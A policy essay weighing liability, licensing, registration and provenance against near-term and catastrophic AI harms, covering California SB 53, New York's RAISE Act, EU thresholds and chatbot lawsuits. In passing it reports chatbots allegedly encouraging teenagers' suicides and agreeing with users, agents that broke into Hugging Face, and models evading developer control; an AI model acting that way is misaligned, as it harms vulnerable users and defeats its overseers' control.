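# Liability, licensing, registration and provenance as shared remedies for catastrophic and near-term AI harms

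## The two policy agendas and the four instruments

Two groups of researchers and campaigners have supplied many of the proposals in AI policy. One works on near-term harms, those AI already causes: discrimination, election disinformation, deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) and harm to children. The other works on catastrophic risk, the risk that AI contributes to mass death or very large damage through misuse or loss of human control. The groups disagree about many things, including how likely a catastrophe is, but advocates often recommend the same four legal instruments for both problems: liability, licensing, registration and content provenance. A legislature could satisfy both groups with one law if these advocates are right, but otherwise that law might help only one group or neither.

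### The two agendas

A typical harm on the near-term agenda is a police facial-recognition tool misidentifying a man from a racial minority. The victim is identifiable, and the cause lies as much in institutions as in software. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) traces such errors to how companies assemble their image collections, which can involve mass surveillance and scraping people's photographs without consent. Advocates of this agenda include the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) places their intellectual roots in critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology.

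A common example of catastrophic risk is a person with little scientific training getting a workable design for a pathogen from an AI model. Another is operators being unable to shut down an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such dangers, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, also works mainly on large-scale risks. Roytburg and Miller trace this outlook to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts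 that the letter annoyed some people focused on near-term harms, who thought talk of catastrophe distracted from harms the industry was already causing.

The two agendas are usually called "near-term" and "long-term", but both names are disputed. Bristow and colleagues point out that discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, and the label "near-term" can make people who care about it sound short-sighted. "Long-term" can sound self-congratulatory and is probably inaccurate, since uncontrolled AI could do serious harm within a decade. "Ethics" and "safety" are not much better as labels, because a person jailed because of a biased police tool has a safety problem, and concern for future generations is an ethical view. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that the time labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects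 arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. The answers do not always go together. For example, a cyberattack on hospitals using today's AI would have immediate effects and could still be a catastrophe.

The labels do track a social division among researchers. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or ethics. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between camps. But 51% of authors with at least two papers in the sample had work that matched keywords from both fields, so the split is less clean than the collaboration figures suggest. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts described the two camps' goals as aligned but found recent attempts to bring them together superficial.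 One complained that at a conference meant for both, "the safety groups have money and presence".

### Four instruments, in the order they act

A company that has trained a model to imitate any voice from a few seconds of recording is the model's developer, and a bank that builds the model into its telephone service is a deployer.

Under a licensing rule, a developer needs a regulator's approval before releasing a model or, in a stricter version, before training it. Both camps have looked to medicine for a precedent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 3* compared AI with aircraft and drugs, which American agencies must approve before anyone sells them. The AI Now Institute's *Comparison of FDA Mechanisms and AI Regulatory Proposals* noted that a drug company designs its own studies, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the designs and inspects the trials. It contrasted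 this with many AI proposals, in which the developer or deployer completes the risk assessment itself, following official standards. A bill can therefore require a "license" without most of the checks that the FDA performs on drugs.

Registration takes effect at release and demands less of the developer, who must enter the voice model in an official register but doesn't need permission to release it. The regulator learns that the model exists and who is responsible for it, which matters when something goes wrong, but it cannot refuse the entry merely because it objects to the model.

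Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was made or changed. A provenance rule applies to the model's output, so the developer would have to mark every clip the model produces. The mark might be a watermark (a hidden signal that software can detect) or a signed record attached to the file.

Liability applies last, after harm has occurred. If a woman sends her savings to a caller using an AI clone of her son's voice, she can sue, and a court decides whether the developer, the deployer or neither must compensate her. Legislators can require proof that the defendant was careless, or they can impose strict liability, which requires no such proof. Much of liability's purpose is to change what companies do before any harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for fraud has a reason to make fraud harder.

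A statute can combine all four instruments, as Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in a September 2023 framework. Each instrument still needs checking against each harm. For example, a watermark on a voice clip does not reduce the risk from a pathogen. A rule that does not reduce the harm it was meant for is a regulatory mismatch.

### Where the idea of shared remedies came from

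Hopes for a common policy program predate the dispute over the pause letter. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for bridging the two sets of concerns in 2019, and *Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) offered a theory of how that might work. Concrete legal proposals grew more alike in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause*, a sequel to the letter, made seven recommendations, including controls on access to computing power, more money for safety research, liability for harm caused by AI, and standards for identifying AI-generated content. The last two are also relevant to fraud and disinformation.

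Gebru and colleagues were meanwhile trying to influence the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, had proposed duties for developers of general-purpose models, but it exempted any developer whose instructions excluded all high-risk uses and who had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues objected that this would let a large company avoid the duties with a boilerplate disclaimer and leave the responsibility with smaller firms that cannot inspect the training data. More than 50 organizations and individuals joined them, according to the AI Now Institute. They argued from biased outputs, hate speech, leaked personal information and companies evading responsibility, not from catastrophic risk.

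The Center for AI Safety's one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* opens with the claim that people concerned with catastrophic AI harms and people concerned with near-term ones have considerably overlapping regulatory aims, and that consensus would help get rules adopted. It then picks out three proposals, without claiming that the list is complete, and supports each with a reason from each agenda.

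| Proposal | Where it came from | Reason from near-term harms | Reason from catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability for AI harms | The brief by Gebru and colleagues | Redress for harms from misinformation and algorithmic bias | Companies make safety a priority instead of an afterthought |
| Regulation throughout the product cycle, including training data | The same brief | Less algorithmic bias; no profit from copyrighted work without payment to its creators | Fewer systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend; slower research on AI capabilities |
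| Human oversight of automated systems | The EU's proposed AI Act | Less bias and less spread of false information | People can detect and disable a hazardous system before it causes harm |

Of the statement's proposals, only liability is one of the four instruments. Regulation throughout the product cycle could involve a license or a register, but the statement proposes neither and does not mention marking AI output. The Center for AI Safety also hoped that scrutiny of training data would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research", an aim that Gebru and colleagues had not expressed. A regulator who shared that aim might welcome delay, whereas one who cared only about bias would want the product released once the data had been checked.

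### Backing the same rule for different reasons

Lawyers call this kind of alliance an incompletely theorized agreement. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that the parties to a legal controversy often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation of it, without addressing fundamental principles. When they cannot agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, a utilitarian and a follower of Kant can both vote for a speed limit. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, explained that people can also agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" and put off deciding what it covers. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) reproduces his example of people who all know murder is wrong but still disagree about abortion.

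Stix and Maas applied the idea to AI. They thought such an agreement suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical need is urgent, and they illustrated its benefits with two historical examples. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on shared standards for work with recombinant DNA, while nanotechnology researchers spent the early 2000s in a public feud that may have reduced their influence over policy. For AI, Stix and Maas suggested agreements on norms for publishing risky research, limits on military uses, defenses against disinformation, and protection of citizens from opaque manipulation. Disinformation is a good example of a shared concern, because a society that cannot tell what is true is worse at both running elections and handling emergencies. None of the four is a proposal for liability, licensing or a register.

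The agreement on banning disclaimers should hold, because a judge could apply the ban without knowing why either side supports it. Suppose a statute barred developers from using any term in their instructions to shift responsibility for flaws in how they trained a model. Gebru and colleagues would support it to protect deployers and the people whom biased models harm, while the Center for AI Safety would support it to keep pressure on the company best placed to make the model safer.

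Agreement on regulation throughout the product cycle is weaker than it sounds, because the two agendas differ on which models to cover. A drafter worried about catastrophe will probably want a coverage threshold, an amount of computing power, revenue or users above which the law applies, and will set it high enough to catch only frontier models, the most capable of their time. Gebru and colleagues wanted much wider coverage, including mundane statistical models that predict health risks from hospital data or allocate welfare benefits, some of which need very little computing power. Examiners would also need different tests for the two agendas, since a test for bias across racial groups doesn't show whether a model can help to design a pathogen. Stix and Maas anticipated this sort of failure, warning that an agreement that stops at a phrase such as "responsible AI development" hides the conflict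 and produces no policy.

### Common ground in the research literature

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for overlap between AI ethics and AI safety in 3,555 research papers, about half from each field. (These figures come from the October revision; the first version, in March 2026, used 3,550 papers.) The papers were meant to represent each field's formal literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research, because they found it unclear what the term covers in practice. They drew up a list of risks and a list of remedies for each field, and assigned each paper up to three categories. A paper showed overlap when it fell into a category from the other field's list.

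They found seven shared areas of risk: AI systems that nobody can explain, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, opaque training data, conditions that change after training, and malicious use. Shared remedies included auditing, methods for learning human values, and defenses against misuse. The two fields often use the same heading for different things. Ethics researchers treat governance mainly as a way to assign liability and keep companies accountable, whereas safety researchers care more about whether a system stays reliable over its life. "Data provenance" in these papers usually refers to the origin of training data rather than the marking of model outputs.

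Two fields can also cover the same topic without engaging with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field's arguments and how far it combines both fields' concerns. On those scores, 95.4% of the papers do neither to any great extent. Of the other 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without much argument, 32 reject the other field's framing, and 59 use ideas from both fields to work on a shared problem, which the researchers call critical bridging. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand. Agreement was modest at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgments, so the higher figures are a weaker check than they appear. Nobody independently checked the sorting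 into risks and remedies.

The ethics list of remedies has a "Redress and liability" category, which occurs 72 times. The safety list has no equivalent, even though liability is the only one of the four instruments that the Center for AI Safety endorsed in its statement. Watermarking and content provenance occur 4 times, also in the ethics list, and neither list has a category for licensing or registration. Based on the percentages, about nine of the 163 papers that engage with or draw on the other field discuss legal liability, and about five discuss controls on high-risk development and deployment, the nearest thing to a license.

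These counts may be too low. The March version relied on titles and abstracts, which may not mention a legal recommendation made at the end of a paper. The October revision used full texts to score engagement, but both versions leave out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the safety community argues about policy. Technical papers are also unlikely to propose licensing schemes. The study is good evidence that researchers in the two fields worry about some of the same defects in AI systems, but it provides very little evidence on whether they would support the same law.

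## Tracing each harm and deciding which companies a law covers

Researchers can agree about a defect in AI systems and still want laws aimed at different companies. Someone drafting a bill has to work out how each harm happens and who could have stopped it. The chain usually runs from a developer to a deployer to a user, and a platform such as a social network may spread the result before it reaches a victim. Lawyers call the party who could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider, and a legal duty usually does the most good when it falls on that party.

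### Five harms, from developer to victim

| Harm | Developer | Deployer | User | Platform | Victim | Probable least-cost avoider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring | Vendor that trains a résumé-ranking model | Employer | Recruiter who follows the ranking | Usually none | Rejected applicant | Vendor for flaws in the model, employer for how it uses the scores |
| Election disinformation | Maker of a voice or video generator | App that offers the generator | Person who fakes a candidate's speech | Social network | Voters and the candidate | Social network, once the clip is circulating |
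| Sexual deepfake | Publisher of an open image model | "Nudify" app, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes | Classmate who uploads a photograph | App store, social network | Person in the photograph | The app |
| Harm to a child from a chatbot | Maker of the language model | Companion-chatbot company | The child | App store | The child | Companion-chatbot company |
| Catastrophe, such as an engineered pathogen | Frontier developer | Often none | Person seeking a weapon, or nobody if an agent escapes control | None, though a DNA supplier may be involved | The public | Frontier developer, and the DNA supplier for a pathogen |

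The last column is a matter of judgment, and the entry on hiring is disputed. Employers are normally liable for unfair hiring, and New York City requires them to audit the hiring tools they use, including tools they did not develop. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, report the counterargument that vendors should be liable because they are best placed to prevent a tool from discriminating. A vendor can fix a flawed model once for all its customers, but the employer chooses the cutoff score and knows who applied, so a sensible law would probably give both a duty.

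The developer can best prevent sexual deepfakes before release, by keeping sexual images out of the training data. It cannot take back an open model once it has published it for anyone to download and run. The nudify app's owner could prevent the harm by shutting the app down, and society would lose nothing of value. But the owner may be hard to find, which is a reason to give app stores a duty as well.

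A child harmed by a companion chatbot is both the user and the victim, so penalizing misuse would be pointless. The company that runs the chatbot designs its personality, can see the whole conversation and decides whether to check ages. The developer of the underlying model may not know that the user is a child.

Responsibility for election disinformation is harder to assign. The person who fakes a candidate's speech is the culprit but may be anonymous or abroad. The social network can remove the clip, but it may have only hours before the vote and must first decide whether the clip is satire.

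So in four of the five cases, a duty that fell only on the model's developer would miss someone better placed to act. The case for regulating developers is clearest for catastrophes, because an AI agent that escapes control may have no deployer or user to hold responsible. But even there, anyone making a pathogen needs DNA, and the company that supplies it could refuse.

### Mismatched rules and conflicting goals

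Guha and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists based mostly at Stanford, examined proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They checked each proposal for regulatory mismatch and for value conflict, which arises when a law pursues goals that it cannot fully achieve together.

Guha and colleagues use pathogens as their main example of mismatch. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training tried to find out whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers that probably would not screen orders. News coverage of the exercise fed calls to restrict large language models. Guha and colleagues looked up the same topics on Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers. They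 suggested that governments might prevent more harm by investigating laboratories outside the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that screen DNA orders. They advised drafters to check first whether a harm is specific to AI or calls for a reform that need not mention AI.

The Wikipedia comparison is weak evidence about current models because it involved chatbots from 2023. The argument for checking suppliers holds up better, since even a person with a much more capable model still has to obtain the DNA.

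A rule can also target the right harm but fail because of how companies comply. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, treats a hiring method as suspect if it selects a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate. For example, if a tool passes 50% of white applicants, it should pass at least 40% of Black applicants. Guha and colleagues found that companies commonly meet this standard by discarding information that correlates closely with race or sex. If that information includes the best predictor of job performance, the tool passes the test but judges applicants less accurately, which hardly makes it fairer to them.

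Conflicts between values are harder to resolve through better drafting. To measure racial bias, an agency needs to know people's race, but the Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to limit the personal data they hold. Of 25 agencies that had to assess whether their programs were equitable, 21 reported problems with data.

The two agendas conflict more directly over open models. People worried about catastrophe may want to restrict them because nobody can recall a model after its release, but Guha and colleagues point out that openness makes bias easier for outsiders to find and fix. A single clause on releasing models could not fully satisfy both groups.

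Guha and colleagues conclude that AI regulation cannot be "all things to all people", a phrase they borrow from the law professor Mark Lemley. They warn against bills that promise safety, fairness, accuracy and privacy all at once, as though these goals never conflicted. Legislators who write only general principles leave companies and agencies to make the same trade-offs.

This warning applies most strongly to a single rule meant to serve many purposes. A statute with a separate rule for each harm can avoid most mismatches, though it still has to settle conflicts like the one over open models. Guha and colleagues mostly set aside political feasibility, and they accept that political constraints sometimes lead legislators to choose an imperfect design. Much of the appeal of a joint bill is that it can attract a broad coalition. Their test can identify a poorly targeted clause, but it can't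 determine whether that coalition is worth having.

### Coverage thresholds in California, New York and the EU

*California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, became law in September 2025 and applies only to companies that train very large models. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for fine-tuning, which is further training after the original run. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

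Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarize their assessments of that risk.

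SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people; or
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.

The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
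- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. If the Wikipedia comparison is right, many of the answers the MIT students received would fall under that exclusion. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm.

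The number of people was higher in an earlier draft, at more than 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The phrase "single incident" may matter more than either number. A chatbot that contributed to the deaths of 60 children in 60 homes over a year would exceed the current number, but it would be hard to call those deaths one incident. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected a million applicants would also fall outside the definition, because it would cause no deaths, injuries or property damage.

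New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless Congress overrides state laws of this kind first. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, limits the act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, and it does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

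The EU AI Act has two compute thresholds for general-purpose models, both lower than the American one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ operations as the sign of a general-purpose model, if it can generate language, images or video. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models.

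The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the rules on models are enforceable from August 2, 2026.

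The EU threshold is also more flexible. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold as technology advances.

Systemic risk covers much more than the American definition of catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale". The term therefore includes both catastrophic and near-term harms. But the duties fall on developers of the most capable or influential models, which excludes most companies that sell hiring tools or run nudify apps.

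### Four companies under SB 53

The companies below are invented, and so are their figures.

| Company | What it trains | Revenue last year | Covered by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify app | Fine-tunes an open image model with 10¹⁹ operations | $3 million | No |
| Hiring-software vendor | Trains its own résumé-ranking model with 10²¹ operations | $900 million | No |
| Companion-chatbot company | Fine-tunes an open language model with 10²³ operations | $200 million | No |
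| Frontier developer | Trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations | $10 billion | Yes, as a large frontier developer |

The nudify app falls far short of the compute threshold. The case would be harder if the app's maker had fine-tuned an open model whose original developer had already used more than 10²⁶ operations, because SB 53 counts the original training run and the fine-tuning together when it measures a model. But the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, so on the most natural reading, the original developer's total does not count toward the app maker's. The EU's rule is more explicit. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute.

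SB 53 doesn't cover the hiring vendor, even though it earns well over $500 million, because it has not trained a frontier model. The revenue threshold only separates large frontier developers from other frontier developers. The vendor's résumé ranker does only one job, so it probably isn't a foundation model. If the vendor replaced the ranker with paid access to another company's frontier model, SB 53 would still not apply to the vendor, because the other company did the training.

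If the companion-chatbot company trained its own model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would become a frontier developer, though not a large one, and would have to report critical safety incidents. Under SB 53, a single death counts as one if it results from loss of control of a model or from unauthorized access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A child's suicide after months of conversation with the chatbot would normally not count, because a chatbot can give a lonely child terrible advice while its company has full control of it.

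Under SB 53, the frontier developer has to publish its framework and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. It also has to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It doesn't have to test whether its model discriminates, produces sexual images of real people or harms children. The law limits both the companies and the harms it covers, and the near-term harms in this example fall outside it even when the company is covered. If legislators lowered both thresholds for companies far enough to cover the nudify app, its developer would have to publish a plan for managing bioweapon risk, but the law still wouldn't stop the app from making fake nudes.

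California's legislators did not intend this bill to regulate those harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in focusing on catastrophe. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, describes separate state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

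### Choosing a threshold for each harm

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are useful for any coverage threshold.

Compute gives early warning, because a company plans a large training run in advance. It is harder for outsiders to verify, because the developer holds the records. Compute is also only a rough proxy for danger, and it gets worse as better methods produce the same capabilities with fewer operations. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require another law. The European Commission can change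 its threshold, but California's department can only make recommendations to the legislature. The revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but it does the same for a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sold very little.

A threshold based on use applies to anyone who uses AI for a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants or simulating a companion. It would cover the hiring vendor, the chatbot company and the nudify app, whatever their size. It works poorly for catastrophic harms, because no company markets a model for making pathogens. It also creates a lot of work, because each use needs its own standards and a regulator may have to supervise thousands of small companies.

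That work can be slow, as it has been for the EU's rules on high-risk uses of AI, which include hiring. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the required standards by October 2026. Partly because of the delay, legislators postponed the rules for listed uses to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, to August 2028.

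Counting users is a reasonable way to find companies whose mistakes spread widely, such as social networks and popular chatbots, but it can miss harmful products with few users. A nudify app with 200 customers can do serious damage in one school, and the count leaves out the people in its pictures. A single user might be enough to cause harm with a pathogen. Nobody can reliably count the users of an open model that people run on their own computers, and for other products the count is available only after release. The EU uses user counts as a secondary criterion. Annex XIII of the AI Act, which lists the criteria for designating a model, presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. The Commission can also consider the number of registered end-users.

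A threshold based on risk would match the harm best, because the law would cover any model that could do a specified kind of damage. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it, and the company that knows the most about the model has a reason to play down the result. Guha and colleagues found that terms such as "high risk" and "dangerous" capabilities have no settled meaning. They also noted that companies update AI systems often, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new assessment, without delaying those that fix a safety problem.

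A joint bill can use a different test for each harm to decide which companies it covers. A compute threshold suits catastrophic harms, along with a power to designate smaller models that prove dangerous. A test based on what the system is used for suits hiring tools, nudify apps and companion chatbots, and a threshold based on the number of users suits a duty on social networks to deal with election fakes. A frontier developer that also runs a companion chatbot would then have two sets of duties, and a small company that runs only the chatbot would have one.

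## Writing liability rules for harm to identifiable people

A company covered by a liability rule usually pays only if somebody sues and can prove a case. In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant must show four things: the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm), the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is of a kind for which courts award money. A product liability claim requires a defect in the product instead of a breach. Legislators can make any of these elements easier or harder to prove, and recent lawsuits over chatbots and children show where claims are most likely to fail.

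### Garcia, Raine and the cases that followed

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, after her son Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations. Sewell was 14 when he downloaded the app, which was then rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*, in conversations that became romantic and sexual, and he wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In his last exchange, he told the character he could come home to it right away, and the reply encouraged him. He killed himself moments later. Garcia also sued the company's two founders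 and Google, their former employer, which had rehired them in a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim, so the ruling did not establish that the app caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the terms were not in the court filings and that judges still had to approve them. Character Technologies has since filed for bankruptcy (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The best-known American ruling on chatbot liability is therefore a preliminary one by a single trial judge, which no other court has to follow.

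The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT coached their son to kill himself. Their claims are wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In February 2026 a judge combined their case with 11 others, over Matthew Raine's objection, and paused all of them until a new judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Most of the claimants are not children. Five of the eight cases in the original motion concern deaths, and two of the five people who died were minors, according to a post on a law professors' blog (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

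The ChatGPT cases have moved slowly. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the new judge was still settling who would lead the plaintiffs' legal team. The court does not appear to have decided by early December 2026 whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is protected speech. Plaintiffs continue to file new cases, including one that Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, announced in October over the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15 and, according to his family's lawyers, had no history of mental illness.

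Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida, which sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and other users by telling them its products were safe when they were not. A state that sues over misleading claims doesn't usually have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Iowa brought a separate count over how OpenAI tests agents. These complaints are unusual because they bring both harm to children and loss of control over AI before one court.

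### Duty: who has to protect the child

Companies often start by denying that they owed the victim any duty. Judge Conway rejected that argument for now. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman's critique of the whole order, she reasoned that the defendants had released the app and so created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The no-duty argument is stronger when the victim never used the product. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

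A legislature can end the dispute over whether companies have a duty to protect children by writing that duty into law. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require chatbot developers and deployers to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. The duty would cover a chatbot's design, development and operation, and companies would have to test for such harm and publish the results. A family would then only have to argue about whether the company's precautions were reasonable.

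The drafter also has to decide which company owes the duty. Suppose a companion-chatbot company buys a language model from a larger developer and gives it a personality. A harmed user's family will want to sue both, especially if the smaller company has little money. *Garcia* shows how they might hold the developer liable. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. The plaintiff alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and had supplied computing services fitted to the start-up's needs, and Judge Conway found those allegations sufficient.

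The order is narrower than Goldman suggests. He worries that any company that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for what they make, and that developers would respond by not sharing their models. But Judge Conway said that Garcia would not have a component claim if the start-up had merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public. A company that helps a customer adapt a model for a children's app should probably still worry about liability.

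The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, puts most of the responsibility on developers. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer would be liable for intentionally misusing a system, or for changing its purpose, function or design without the developer's authorization. Otherwise, the deployer could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer is solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. This rule fits an employer that buys a finished product, but it fits a companion-chatbot company poorly, because the company's own choices about personality and memory may have harmed a child, and the developer may well have authorized them. A drafter could fix this by defining anyone who designs a chatbot for the public as its developer, even if someone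 else trained the model.

### Negligence, defect or strict liability

In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company should have done more. American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, omitting a precaution is negligent when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss.

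A hypothetical company runs a chatbot with a large teenage audience. Software that detects talk of suicide and ends the role-play would cost $3 million a year. Without it, there is a 50% chance each year of a death that a jury would value at $10 million. The expected loss of $5 million a year exceeds the cost of the software, so leaving it out is negligent. Human reviewers would prevent a second risk of the same size but would cost $8 million a year. Leaving them out is not negligent, so if the second risk leads to a death, the family receives nothing.

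Under strict liability the company would have to pay the expected $5 million in damages, but it still would not hire the reviewers, because they would cost more. If teenagers bring in only $4 million a year in profit, the company would do better to stop serving them. A negligence court would rarely examine whether the company should serve them at all. Weil, a law professor, makes this argument about frontier models in *Your AI Breaks It?* He wants courts to treat frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. He compares negligence law to a court that asks whether a driver was speeding but never whether the trip was worth the risk. Under negligence, an AI company that carries out the usual tests before release will probably escape liability, even if its engineers know that users can get around the safeguards.

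Product liability falls somewhere between the two. The claimant still has to prove a defect, even though lawyers often call it strict. Under the AI LEAD Act, a family alleging a defective design would have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. The Raines have some evidence of this kind. Bloomberg Law reports that they allege OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. The families in the combined cases also point to ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to agree with users.

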